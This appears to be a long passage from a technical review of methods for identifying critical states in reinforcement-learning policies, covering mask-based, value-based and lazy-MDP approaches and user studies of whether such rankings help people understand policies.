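In Pong and in Breakthrough, a board game, attacking a tenth of the steps was enough to ruin the agent's play when StateMask chose them. In Connect 4 and Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty shoot-out, StateMask had hardly any advantage. These attacks show that the selected steps matter together, but not that the agent's decisions at the other steps were unnecessary.

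The individual choices are mostly easy to understand. In Pong, frames in which the ball was approaching the agent's paddle scored highest. In a StarCraft II game that the agent won by an early attack, the first building decisions scored high. The last steps scored low; by then the opponent's army was gone, and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings automatically.

### RICE and the assumption behind a simpler mask

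*RICE* simplifies the training of the mask. The mask network maximises the masked policy's return, plus a small bonus, α, for each random action, instead of keeping that return close to the original policy's. Cheng and colleagues justify this by assuming that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy's own. Every term in the performance difference lemma is then a loss or zero, so the masked policy cannot outperform the original, and maximising its return minimises the difference between the two.

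The new version took 16.8% less time to train on average and had similar fidelity scores in eight tasks. In a driving simulator, training time fell from about 30 to 25 hours.

However, the assumption can fail for policies that still make serious mistakes. The 2023 paper had already tried the simpler objective on weaker agents in four games, three of them only half trained. The masked agents outperformed the originals, which the lemma rules out if the assumption holds. The mask had raised the return by replacing some of the original agents' mistakes with random actions, so the states where they made those mistakes appeared unimportant. In Breakthrough, the masked return differed from the original by 28.6%, compared with 12.9% for StateMask, and the fidelity scores were also worse. This is a concern for *RICE*, which is meant to improve policies that have stopped learning before reaching their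 best.

The size of the bonus also limits what we can learn from a mask about replaceable decisions. The appendix of *RICE* gives α, the bonus for each randomised step, as 0.0001 in a table and as 0.01 in the text. A run of HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, lasts 1,000 steps, so randomising all of them would earn a bonus of 0.1 or 10 points, compared with the policy's ordinary reward of about 2,024. The mask is therefore unlikely to randomise a decision if doing so lowers the reward even slightly.

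Cheng and colleagues then used the critical states to train the policy further. They started some training runs in these states and others at the normal beginning, and rewarded the agent for exploring. In the driving task, the average reward rose from 10.3 to 17.0, but only to 11.7 when they picked the starting states at random. The choice of states made much less difference in four simulated movement tasks. In Hopper, for example, the reward was 3,664 with states chosen using the mask and 3,649 with random ones.

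A state can be useful for further training without being one where the default would do harm, and vice versa. Cheng and colleagues point out that the policy may already choose the best action in a critical state, so training from that state again improves it very little.

StateMask explains one agent at a time, even in games with several agents. Two agents on a team can compensate for each other, just as two decisions by the same agent can, so using a separate mask for each agent may result in both agents' decisions being marked unimportant. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the approach to groups of agents, which share information about masked states during training.

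### Finding critical frames in videos

All of these methods replace actions and run the policy again. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) instead presents the Deep State Identifier, which uses only recorded videos and their returns and doesn't need the policy or a record of its actions.

It consists of two neural networks. The first learns to predict the return from a whole video. The second assigns each frame a value between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies the frame by this value, so that a low value fades it out. Three terms in the training objective shape these values:

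- The first network should still predict the return accurately from the frames with high values.
- The sum of the values should be small.
- The first network should predict poorly from the rest of the video, which remains after the system inverts the values.

In a grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball, the researchers marked the frames they considered critical, such as those around opening a door. The detector reached an F1 score of 80.3% with all three terms and 69.0% with only the first. A high F1 score means that the detector flagged most of the marked frames and few others.

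The detector also detected a dependence between decisions. Its average confidence for frames around opening an ordinary door was 81% when the agent had the key and 67% when it didn't. Opening doors contributes more to success once the agent has the key. A method that merged all door openings into one state would miss this difference.

But a frame can predict the return without containing a decision that affects it. In Pong, once the ball has passed the agent's paddle, the frame strongly predicts that the agent will lose the point, but no action can prevent the loss. The training objective does not distinguish such frames from those in which the agent could still have saved the point.

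Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the detector by disturbing the agent's actions. In Pong, they trained it on 21,500 recorded games of 200 frames each and disturbed the actions at the 30 frames with the highest values. The agent's win rate fell by 78 percentage points when the training videos came from a single policy and by 86 when they came from several, compared with 65 for EDGE.

The results changed when the attacks were used on policies that had supplied no training videos. These policies differed from the original ones in random seed, length of training or network architecture.

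| New policy differs in | 30 random frames | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 63 | 31 | 85 |
| Length of training | 50 | 31 | 84 |
| Network architecture | 50 | 40 | 77 |

The numbers are falls in the winning rate, in percentage points. Choosing frames at random already lowered the winning rate a great deal, so a large fall in Pong is weak evidence for a ranking unless it is compared with this baseline. The detector trained on one policy did worse than random choice on every kind of new policy, so moments that are critical for one Pong player can't be assumed to be critical for another.

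## Using the policy's own estimates, or training it to act rarely

Replacing actions and training a mask both require running the policy many times. A trained network often contains estimates of how much a choice matters, and reading them takes one pass through the network for each state. An analyst who can retrain the agent can instead penalize it for each decision, so that it learns to decide only when it matters enough and otherwise leave the action to a default.

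### Entropy and gaps between action values

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed two tests for a critical state. The first uses entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the actions. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, then

entropy(s) = − sum over a of π(a|s) × ln π(a|s)

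Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks all of them equally often. A state counts as critical if its entropy is below a chosen threshold. The second test uses the action values that many training algorithms learn along with the policy:

gap(s) = highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over all actions

Here a state counts as critical if the gap is above a threshold. The gap estimates the loss from taking one random action instead of the best one. True criticality with n = 1 measures the same loss by simulation.

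Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from the uncertainty about the return, part of which disappears once we know the action. They define the importance of a state as this reduction:

importance(s) = variance of the return − average variance of the return once the action is fixed = variance of Q(s, a) across actions

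The last step uses the law of total variance. Karino and colleagues weight all actions equally when computing the variance, and they label the 10% of states with the highest variance as critical. Because of this quota, they label some states critical even in a task where no choice matters.

Suppose an agent can move left, stay or move right. On a ledge, moving right is fatal and the other two actions are equally good. At a junction, moving left is best and the other two actions each lose half the reward. The entropy figures assume a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/0.1), the form that training with an entropy bonus produces.

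| | Ledge | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Q for left, stay, right | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Highest Q minus average Q | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Variance of Q | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Loss if the default is "stay" | 0 | 0.45 |
| Loss if the default is "right" | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The gap is the same at the ledge and the junction. Variance ranks the ledge first because squaring the differences gives extra weight to the one disastrous action. Entropy ranks the junction first because on the ledge the policy divides its choices between two good actions. Changing the default action can also reverse the order, as the last two rows show.

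In an 11-by-11 maze with cliffs down the middle column, Karino and colleagues found the highest variance in the one safe cell between the cliffs. In Breakout, the variance was high when the paddle had to move at once to reach the ball, but not when it was already certain to hit it. They also used the measure to make the agent explore less in critical states, which cut the median time to learn the maze's shortest path from 22,815 steps to 6,450. These results are good evidence that the measure finds states where a wrong action does a lot of harm, but they do not show that a default action would be good enough in the other 90% of states.

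### When the estimates mislead

A policy can be confident even when its choice of action barely matters. Training for return alone often produces a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q-value. If three actions have Q-values of 0.901, 0.900 and 0.900, such a policy has zero entropy, although a wrong choice lowers the expected return by only 0.001. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with SAC, whose entropy bonus encourages random behaviour wherever the choice has little effect.

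Even then, they found the Q-values more reliable than entropy. One reason is that the environment clips commands, reducing any above the permitted maximum to that maximum. A policy can therefore get the entropy bonus by varying its commands only above the maximum, which gives it high entropy even though the action it takes is always the same.

Some recent work instead treats high entropy as the sign of a critical state. *CARL* does this for language-model agents, after finding that entropy was clearly higher in states where resampling the action changed the reward a lot. *DiVeR* (2026) similarly samples several actions from a robot policy and treats strong disagreement between them as a sign that the choice matters, for example just before the robot grasps an object.

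Both readings can be right because they apply to different kinds of training. An entropy bonus makes the policy spread probability across actions when the choice doesn't matter, so low entropy suggests that it does. Without such a bonus, a policy may give similar probabilities to actions that lead to very different results. An analyst who doesn't know how the policy was trained can't tell which reading applies.

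Q-values can be wrong too. SAC learns "soft" Q-values, which include the bonus for future randomness. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) examined them in a simulated vehicle that was about to leave its path. Only a small range of actions would have kept it on course, but the soft Q-values favoured others because the policy would behave very randomly in the states that followed. Ordinary Q-values learned from the same data showed the narrow range of good actions. This is a problem for the gap that Huang and colleagues compute from SAC's values. Karino and colleagues avoided it in their walking-robot experiment by setting the entropy bonus to zero.

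Q-values are also least reliable for actions the agent has rarely tried. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrated this in a toy problem with a single state, where the training data covered only part of the range of actions. When the policy sampled more widely, the estimates for the uncovered actions moved far from their true values. Both the gap and the variance use the Q-values of every action, so a few bad estimates for actions the policy never takes can make an ordinary state look critical.

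In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also use variance across actions, but they measure it instead of reading it from a network. They study language models that use software tools over several turns. At a fixed point in the conversation, they sample several responses and continue each one several times. Differences between the responses' average rewards show the effect of the choice, while differences among continuations of the same response are noise. The two are easy to confuse. In one group of runs, the model always declined to call a tool, yet the reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of later events.

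Chen and colleagues tested the measure by training the model on one response at a time. In one set of tasks, a tool that the model needs becomes available partway through. The variance was 0.027 for the response after the tool appeared and 0.010 for the response before. Training only the later response raised accuracy from 14% to 28.3%, while training only the earlier one lowered it to 9.5%. In tasks with a missing piece of information, the variance was higher for the earlier response, but training on that response had only a small advantage, with a gain of 3.8 percentage points compared with 1 for the later response. The better result in each set is an average over four training runs, while the other is reported as a single figure.

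A mistaken estimate can be informative. If a driving policy's Q-values are nearly equal at a red light, the network has probably not learned that stopping matters. Huang and colleagues want users to see such omissions before deciding whether to trust the policy. Substitution experiments show which decisions affect the outcome, so a state with a small gap between Q-values but a large measured loss would be a good place to look for a blind spot.

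Finally, the gap and the variance compare the policy with random actions, which may not be the analyst's default. If Q is available, the analyst can instead calculate V(s) − Q(s, d) for any default action d without running the policy again. However, this is still the loss from using the default once, which at the corner of the L-shaped corridor was only a tenth of the loss from using it on every visit.

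### Charging the agent for taking control

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, build the default into training. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A lazy-MDP adds one action, "be lazy", which lets a default policy choose the action for that step. Any other action counts as taking control and reduces the agent's reward by η. The default policy can be random, a hand-written program or another trained network. It can also repeat the previous action, if the state includes that action.

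The rule for when to take control follows from comparing the two options. Let Q₊(s, a) be the value of taking control in state s with action a, after subtracting η for this step and the expected costs of later ones. If the agent defers, the default policy picks the action and the agent saves η:

value of deferring = average of Q₊(s, a) over the default policy's actions + η

The agent should take control if its best action is worth more than this:

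highest Q₊(s, a) − average of Q₊(s, a) over the default policy's actions > η

Jacq and colleagues call the left-hand side the lazy-gap and prove the same rule. A corollary in both the preprint and the conference version reverses the condition, so that the agent defers when the gap exceeds η. This contradicts the proof and is presumably a misprint.

If the default is uniformly random, the lazy-gap has the same form as Huang and colleagues' gap, but Q₊ belongs to an agent that is penalized for taking control. In the corridor, for example, suppose the default is "always right", the penalty η is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the exit gives a reward of 1. From the corner, the agent has to take control for four moves down. Discounted to the corner, the reward is worth 0.729 and the four penalties total 0.344, so taking control is worth 0.385, compared with 0 for deferring forever.

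The lazy-gap at the corner is 0.139, more than the penalty for taking control, so the agent correctly takes control under the rule. With the original policy's Q-values, the gap would be only 0.073, less than the penalty, and the agent would keep pushing against the wall. Those Q-values are for a policy that turns the corner on the next step without a penalty, so they understate the loss from deferring.

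η determines how much control the agent takes. Jacq and colleagues prove that the agent has no reason to take control in any state once η reaches the largest lazy-gap under the default policy. In the corridor, this limit is 1, because a single move from the last cell earns the whole reward. But an agent that starts at the entrance stops taking control at an η of about 0.21, because η is deducted for each of the four moves it needs. The useful range of η can therefore be much narrower than the theoretical one.

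### What lazy agents leave to the default

Jacq and colleagues first tested the idea in a grid with three rivers, where the default policy was optimal except on the bridges. It moved randomly there and could fall into the water. The lazy-gap was positive only on the bridges, as it should be. In a second grid, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, and the default policy was random. As η rose from 0.008 to 0.05, the agent took control in fewer states, until it did so only in the passages between rooms and around the treasure.

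They also compared the lazy-gap with two simpler measures in this second grid. The difference between the best and second-best Q-values highlighted every state along the optimal path. The difference between the best and worst Q-values, which Grushin and colleagues use as their proxy for APE-X, mostly reflected how close the agent was to the treasure. The lazy-gap picked out the key, the doors and the treasure.

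In Atari games, the lazy agents again had a random default. In Breakout, the agent took control shortly before the ball reached the paddle. In Bowling, it took control while preparing to throw and deferred to the default once the ball was rolling. These examples are plausible, but they are selected scenes rather than a systematic test.

In a second Atari experiment, Jacq and colleagues measured how often lazy agents needed to take control in six games that are hard to explore. They compared the agents' scores with those of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values with a neural network. In Gravitar, the lazy agents reached almost 100% of DQN's score while taking control at less than 10% of steps. They exceeded DQN's score in Private Eye while taking control at 20% of steps, and reached 80% of its score in Zaxxon while taking control at less than 30%. In Frostbite, a lazy agent with a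 low penalty for taking control scored twice as much as DQN.

These shares are far lower than those in Pouget and colleagues' experiments with random defaults, where most pruned policies that regained 90% of the original policy's performance followed it at 95% or more of the steps. A likely reason is that the lazy agents learned to cope with random actions, while the pruned policies had not. But the figures are not directly comparable. Jacq and colleagues count a score of zero as 0%, whereas Pouget and colleagues count random play as 0%, which is stricter if random play earns points. DQN is also a modest standard in games that are hard to explore, and each of the lazy agents' results averages only three training runs.

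Part of the lazy agents' success comes from better exploration. Jacq and colleagues added an apple with a small reward to the treasure task. Ordinary agents mostly settled for the apple. With an η of 0.03, a lazy agent kept moving randomly where this was harmless and eventually found the treasure. With an η of 0.05, it never took control.

### Real costs, budgets and longer commitments

*Timing Is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) presents LICRA, a method for learning when to act if actions have a cost, such as fuel or a transaction fee. One policy proposes an action and a second decides whether to carry it out. Otherwise, the agent takes a "null" action, such as leaving an investment alone. As in a lazy-MDP, the agent acts when the benefit exceeds the cost. In LICRA, however, the cost can depend on the state and the action, and the default is always to do nothing.

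In an investment task with a fee for every trade, LICRA reached an average score of 26.4, compared with 19.6 for PPO, a widely used training algorithm. In a driving task that penalized accelerating and braking, LICRA scored 2.63 and PPO scored 0.24. The scores account for these fees and penalties, so they show that LICRA uses its actions well, but not that its policy is easier to understand.

Another driving test comes closer to ranking decisions. The road had three zones with different penalties for driving too slowly, and each use of the accelerator carried a fixed cost. As that cost rose, LICRA increasingly concentrated its actions in the zone with the highest penalty. An analyst could raise the cost in small steps and record the order in which the agent drops its decisions to act.

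LICRA can also work with a budget that limits the number of actions per run. It adds the number of remaining actions to the state and imposes a large penalty for exceeding the limit. This lets the analyst set the maximum number of decisions in advance, which is impossible with a pruned policy. However, the agent's choice to act may now depend on how much of its budget is left, so it can act on a screen early in the run but not on the same screen later.

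Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *TempoRL*, have the agent choose both an action and how many steps to repeat it. A second set of action values covers the length of the repetition. The value of repeating action a for j steps is

Q(s, j | a) = expected discounted reward over the j steps + γʲ × expected Q at the next decision

In the corridor, the agent needs only two decisions, to go right for six steps and down for four. The same two decisions matter when the default is "repeat the previous action". *Towards TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier workshop paper, gives a similar example in which the agent walks around a cliff in 16 steps but needs only three decisions.

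The TempoRL agents could repeat an action at most seven times, which raises the minimum number of decisions needed to get around the cliff to four. Under one exploration schedule, they averaged 5.2 decisions, compared with 27.9 for ordinary Q-learning. The Q-learning average is well above the 16 steps of the shortest path, so the averages presumably include inefficient runs from early in training. TempoRL also learned to reach the goal reliably about 12 times faster than Q-learning.

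Biedenkapp and colleagues list explainability among the advantages of their method, since the agent indicates when it expects to need a new decision. But the objective doesn't reward making fewer decisions, so moving right for six steps brings the same return as moving right for three steps twice. After about 6,000 training runs, the number of decisions around the cliff began to rise, because the values of different lengths had become equal and the agent chose between them randomly. Some decision points therefore reflected only a tie between lengths. A small penalty for each decision, as in a lazy-MDP, would remove such ties.

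*Learning When to Act* (2026) continues this line of work in control engineering. Its agent chooses a control command and how long to wait before the next one, and a safety mechanism limits the wait. The aim is to save communication rather than to explain the policy.

### Penalties for departing from a default policy

A more common way to keep a policy near a default is to penalise the difference between their action probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the policy and π₀ the default policy, the penalty in state s is

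β × sum over a of π(a|s) × ln(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s))

where β sets its weight. The best policy under this penalty picks each action with a probability proportional to π₀(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β), where Q includes the future penalties.

This produces gradual departures from the default instead of a list of decisions. Suppose the default is random and β is 0.45. At the junction, the policy picks the best of the three actions 58% of the time. In a state where the best action is worth only 0.045 more than the others, it still picks that action 36% of the time, compared with 32% for each of the others. With the same action values and an η of 0.1, a lazy agent would always take the best action at the junction and follow the random default in the other state. Jacq and colleagues note this difference, explaining that their agents match the default exactly in some states and are free to do anything in the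 rest.

KL penalties also don't work with a default that always picks one action. Such a default gives every other action zero probability, so any departure from it makes the penalty infinite. To use "repeat the previous action" as the default, the analyst would have to mix in some randomness.

With a uniformly random default, the KL divergence equals the highest possible entropy minus the policy's entropy. SAC's entropy bonus therefore penalises departures from random behaviour, which is why low entropy is informative in Huang and colleagues' policies. Chen and colleagues connect variance to KL divergence too, proving that when the divergence limits a policy to a small change, the variance across actions determines the best possible improvement. For a small limit ε, the improvement is approximately √(2 × ε × variance). Starting from random behaviour with an ε of 0.01, the agent can gain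 about 0.06 on the ledge and 0.03 at the junction.

### Explaining a different policy

A lazy agent shows where it departs from the default without a separate ranking. But it is a new policy and may behave differently from the one the analyst wanted to understand. In the car example, the default is to drive straight on, and the car can earn 0.9 on a winding shortcut or 0.6 on the main road. If the shortcut has two bends, it requires three decisions, including the turn at the fork. With a penalty η of 0.15 per decision, the shortcut is worth only 0.45, so the lazy agent stays on the main road and never takes control. The analyst learns that the main road is a reasonable alternative, but nothing about how the original policy drives the shortcut.

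This matters less to a developer who can deploy the lazy agent instead of the original. An auditor assessing a finished policy could keep that policy fixed and train only the choice between its action and the default. *RICE* does almost exactly this with its learned mask, since rewarding each random step is equivalent to penalizing each of the policy's own steps when all runs have the same length. The result is a pruned policy, so it still only partly explains the original.

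An analyst could also use the given policy as the default. The lazy agent then benefits from taking control wherever that policy is clearly worse than it could be, so its interventions point to the policy's mistakes rather than its valuable decisions. Jacq and colleagues tried this in 60 Atari games, using as defaults DQN agents that had reached half of their final performance. With an η of 0.05, the lazy agents improved faster than DQN trained from scratch but did not reach higher final scores overall. Choosing the best η for each game gave a clear gain, though picking the best of several results favours the method.

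Several systems use a similar arrangement to improve performance. In *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026), a general-purpose policy controls the robot by default, and specialists trained for particular phases of a task can take over and then return control. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller to override a tool-using agent. Its training data measure the effect of a single override, after which the original agent continues, so they don't capture the combined effect of several. To limit this problem, the controller stops intervening for the rest of the run once it has proposed the same type of override three times in a row.

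## Whether the rankings help people understand a policy

A ranking describes the analyst's existing policy, unlike a lazy agent, which is a new policy. The analyst receives a list of states ordered by score, a heatmap that places the scores on a picture of the environment, and recordings of pruned runs that mark where the agent took the default action. The pruning experiments tested whether the scores identify decisions that affect the reward, but not whether reading the list helps a person understand the policy.

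### Choosing the question

The analyst first chooses the pass condition and the default action. In the car example from Pouget and colleagues, these are "was there a crash?" and "continue driving forwards". Suppose that on one journey the policy brakes for a pedestrian, steers round a parked van, takes the exit to its destination and otherwise follows an empty road. Assume that a braking car always stops in time, that nobody drives into it from behind, and that a crash ends the journey. The table shows which decisions matter when the default action replaces them one at a time.

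| Decision | No crash, default "drive on" | No crash, default "brake" | Arrival, default "drive on" | Arrival, default "brake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for the pedestrian | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Steer round the van | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Take the exit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follow the empty road | No | No | No | Yes |

If the condition is "no crash" and the default is "drive on", the list contains the two decisions that prevent a collision. If the default is "brake" instead, no replacement causes a crash, so every run passes and the scores cannot distinguish between the states. If the condition is arrival and the default is "brake", even driving along an empty road matters, because the car would otherwise stand still. Braking for the pedestrian is not on that list because it is the same as the default. An analyst who mistook the list for a safety report would conclude that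 this braking is unimportant.

Pouget and colleagues write that the ranking in their example would show which decisions had the most influence on crashing. This is true of decisions that prevent crashes, but decisions that cause them can rank at the bottom. Suppose the policy swerves into a barrier at a point where driving straight on, the default action, would be safe. Of 100 runs that reach this point, 80 keep the swerve and crash, while 20 take the default and pass. No run fails with the default, so the Ochiai score is zero, the same as for a state that no run visited. An analyst looking for mistakes should therefore compare the pass rates with the policy's action and with the default, here 0% and 100%, as well as reading the top of the list.

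The analyst can then look up the screens behind each top entry and watch two of the ranking runs for it, one with the policy's action and one with the default. Levin and Chockler argue that a ranking helps by giving an analyst fewer places to look for problems. They also suggest passing the pruned policy to a slower, more detailed method of analysis, which would then have to cover only the most important decisions.

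### Reading the MiniGrid heatmap

In MiniGrid, the agent can turn or move forward, and it can face four directions in each square. The published heatmap therefore gives a square up to four colours, one for each direction. The colours run from blue for the lowest Tarantula scores through white to red for the highest. The heatmap covers only the states along one path to the goal. The states where the agent has to turn are mostly red, and those on the straight stretches are mostly blue.

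As in the corridor, the turns matter most, and a viewer can see this at a glance. The states in which the agent faces down in the right-most column also score high, but the colours alone do not show why, and Pouget and colleagues refer readers to their website for the reason.

Readers may also infer more about places from the heatmap than the scores support. The agent sees only a cone in front of it, and the wall and its gap move from run to run. Two squares that look the same to the agent count as the same state, so the colour of a square can reflect what happened elsewhere, in a different layout. Most environments are harder to draw than a grid. For CartPole, Pouget and colleagues plot the scores against the angle of the pole, but an Atari game has no obvious map on which to place thousands of different screens.

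### Comparing a good policy with a poor one

A ranking may also help explain why one policy performs better than another. Pouget and colleagues compared two CartPole policies. One had an average reward of 200, the maximum, and the other, whose training they stopped early, averaged 97. They ranked the states for the better policy and checked how often the two policies chose the same action. Over 1,000 runs, the policies agreed on 80% of the actions in the top 10% of states by Tarantula score, compared with about 64% in all states. In the 10% of states that the agent visited most often, they disagreed greatly.

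Pouget and colleagues conclude that training gets the most important states right first, and that the policies differ mostly in the lower-ranked states. If every state has equal weight, the two policies agree on about 62% of actions outside the top 10%, so most of their disagreements are there, but most of the lost reward does not necessarily come from those states.

CartPole has only two actions, so wherever the good policy changes direction, a policy that disagrees with it repeats the previous action. According to the ranking, this replacement is harmful in the top states. The poor policy disagrees in a fifth of those states, and a few such errors could make the pole fall. The 80% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because two policies that pushed left or right at random would agree half of the time.

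An experimenter could test this explanation by giving the poor policy the good policy's actions only in the top 10% of states. If the reward stayed near 97, the important differences would have to be in lower-ranked states. Using the poor policy as the default when ranking the good one would also show directly where the differences reduce the reward. Testing the claim about what policies learn first would require several policies saved at different stages of training, and this comparison has only one poor policy.

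### Programmers with a list of suspicious statements

Neither Pouget and colleagues nor Levin and Chockler tested their rankings on people, and both say a user study would be needed to show that the method helps with explanation. As indirect evidence, Pouget and colleagues cite studies of programmers who used spectrum-based fault localization (SBFL) to find bugs.

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, asked 34 graduate students to debug two programs, the game Tetris and a library for reading structured text files called NanoXML, with 30 minutes for each. In the main experiment, with 24 students, one group had a list of statements ranked by Tarantula for Tetris and the other had one for NanoXML. Those who fixed Tetris took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it, a difference that was not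 statistically significant. NanoXML was harder, and the list made no significant difference there either.

Among the ten students who solved both tasks, the list cut the average time for Tetris from 14:28 to 8:51, a significant difference. Parnin and Orso conclude that the tool helps experts. However, they identified the experts by their success in the same experiment, so this result is weaker than one for a group chosen in advance.

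The students often jumped several places in the list rather than reading it from top to bottom, and they changed direction about ten times on average. In the follow-up with the other ten students, moving the faulty statement from place 7 to 35 in one list and from 83 to 16 in the other had no significant effect. Ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty statement, but only one stopped using the tool at that point. The others continued for another ten minutes on average. Many students wanted to know why a statement was on the list.

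Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, got much better results with 36 professional programmers and 16 real bugs from larger projects. Each programmer had four bugs to fix. One group received a list with the faulty statement among the first five places, another received one with it in places six to ten, and the third had no list.

| Group | Bugs fixed | Average time for a successful fix |
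|---|---|---|
| Fault in places 1 to 5 | 98% | 11 minutes |
| Fault in places 6 to 10 | 94% | 16 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26 minutes |

The differences in time were statistically significant. They probably understate the benefit, because the averages leave out failed attempts, and 11 of the 15 were in the group without a list.

Xia and colleagues made the lists in this study without an SBFL tool, placing the faulty statement where they wanted it and ordering the others at random. The experiment therefore shows how much a list helps when the fault is certain to be in the top ten, which a real tool cannot guarantee. Pouget and colleagues still take it as evidence that even "mediocre" SBFL tools help. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) summarize the research on such tools as showing that they can speed up experts, but do not help non-experts fix bugs faster and can even make programmers worse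 at detecting faults.

An analyst of a policy has to form an overall picture from many entries, with no test to show when that picture is right, whereas a programmer looks for one fault and knows the repair has worked when the failing test passes. The length of the list is also a problem. About three quarters of Xia and colleagues' participants who had a list read the first five entries in order, but only a third read the first six in order. For a policy with 1,000 ranked states, even the top 10% is 100 entries.

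### People who saw a policy's critical states

Huang and colleagues tested something closer to a ranking of decisions. In their first study, 72 people recruited online judged policies for Pong. One group read only that the policy wins 95% of its games. The other five groups saw small sets of critical states with the policy's action in each. The researchers made up these sets. One was correct, and each of the others had one error, such as a wrong action or a missing critical state.

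Participants noticed wrong actions, which lowered their trust significantly compared with the correct set, and in some situations they were also more willing to take control from the policy. A missing critical state did not significantly lower trust. This matters for ranked lists because a serious fault may show up only as a missing entry. Suppose a car's policy ignores red lights and the default is "drive on". The policy then takes the default action at a red light, so the decision has no importance, and the analyst has to notice that red lights are absent from the top of the list.

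The second study used two policies trained to drive on a simulated motorway. They crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps for the better policy and once per 640 for the other, but the worse policy failed in some simple situations that the better one could handle. Each of sixty people saw both policies in either ten critical states per policy, randomly chosen states, or a one-minute recording. To avoid showing ten versions of the same situation, the researchers grouped similar critical states and picked the most critical one from each group.

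The participants then said how likely they were to take control in nine new situations, seven of which were critical. Only those who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy. They also reported trusting that policy less, but the difference was not significant. This is the best available evidence that seeing a few well-chosen decisions can help people tell two policies apart. However, it covers only one pair of policies, and the researchers chose the states using the policies' estimates of action values rather than by substituting a default action.

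### Summaries of important moments

A single state is often hard to understand without the moments before and after it, so HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, shows short clips. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), the method scores each state in simulated runs by the difference between its highest and lowest action values. It keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring states with their neighbouring steps. When a new state scores higher than the lowest in the collection, its clip replaces the lowest-scoring one.

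A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids near-duplicates by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. If the new state scores higher, its clip replaces the similar state's clip. This lets a less important but different moment stay in the summary. The same procedure would work with SBFL scores, turning a long ranked list into a short video without access to the network.

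*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats sets of critical states and sequences built around them as two established ways to summarise a policy. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard baseline, and *From Actions to Words* compared written summaries against it in a user study.

According to a paper on policy summaries in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), selecting states by entropy or by gaps between action values doesn't account for what the viewer already believes. Most people expect a car to brake for a pedestrian, so a clip of it doing so tells them little, however important the decision is. A clip of a rare situation in which the policy does something unexpected may be more useful. SBFL scores don't account for the viewer's beliefs either, although an analyst could partly correct for this by choosing a default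 that matches what the viewer expects the policy to do.

More recent user studies have tested different kinds of explanation. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how several agents coordinate their tasks. Twenty people each answered questions about summaries from the new method and from a baseline, with bonus payments for correct answers, and did better with the new summaries. A separate study with 21 people tested explanations that respond to a user's queries. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a user study of SBFL rankings of a policy's decisions.

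### A ranking tells where, but not why

A high score identifies a decision without explaining how the network reached it. Parnin and Orso's students had the same complaint about suspicious statements. An analyst can compare pairs of runs to see what the decision achieves, for example by watching the car hit the van when the default replaces the turn, but still needs another tool, such as a saliency map, to study how the network chose the turn.

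The decisions ranked as important may also not be the ones the analyst wants to find. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) gives two driving examples in which the gap between action values is a poor guide to danger. A car following another at a safe distance, with traffic on both sides, has only one good action, keeping its speed, so the gap is large although the situation is not dangerous. Just before an unavoidable collision, the danger is extreme, but the gap is small because all actions are about equally bad.

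They tested the difference with a program that controls the cars around a self-driving car and searches for ways to make it crash. Rewarding the program for reaching states with large gaps produced only slightly more unsafe driving than rewarding it based on the distance to the car ahead. A reward from a classifier trained on human judgements of danger worked better. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe moments in the crashes was 32% with the classifier, compared with 21% with the distance-based reward.

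If a ranking uses driving at the same speed as the default, the safe car's decision has no importance. The unavoidable collision still ranks low, because no replacement action can prevent it. This is reasonable if the analyst wants to know where the policy could still have changed the outcome, but someone who wants a list of dangerous moments needs a different measure.

### Abstract states can be unreadable

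The entries in the ranking are abstract states, which can be hard to interpret. In CartPole, an entry might be "0, 0.4, 0.03, 0.6", meaning that the cart is near the centre and moving at a speed of about 0.4, while the pole leans by about seven degrees and its tip moves at about 0.6. The abstraction drops the signs, so the analyst cannot tell whether the pole is falling or swinging back up. In the Atari games, an entry is a tiny grey picture.

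Storing some of the original screens with each entry would help, as long as they show similar situations. If they don't, the score is an average over different decisions and has no simple explanation. An abstraction made of meaningful features, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle in Breakout, is much easier to read. Levin and Chockler suggest learning the features with a neural network so that the analyst doesn't have to write them by hand, but learned features may be hard to interpret.

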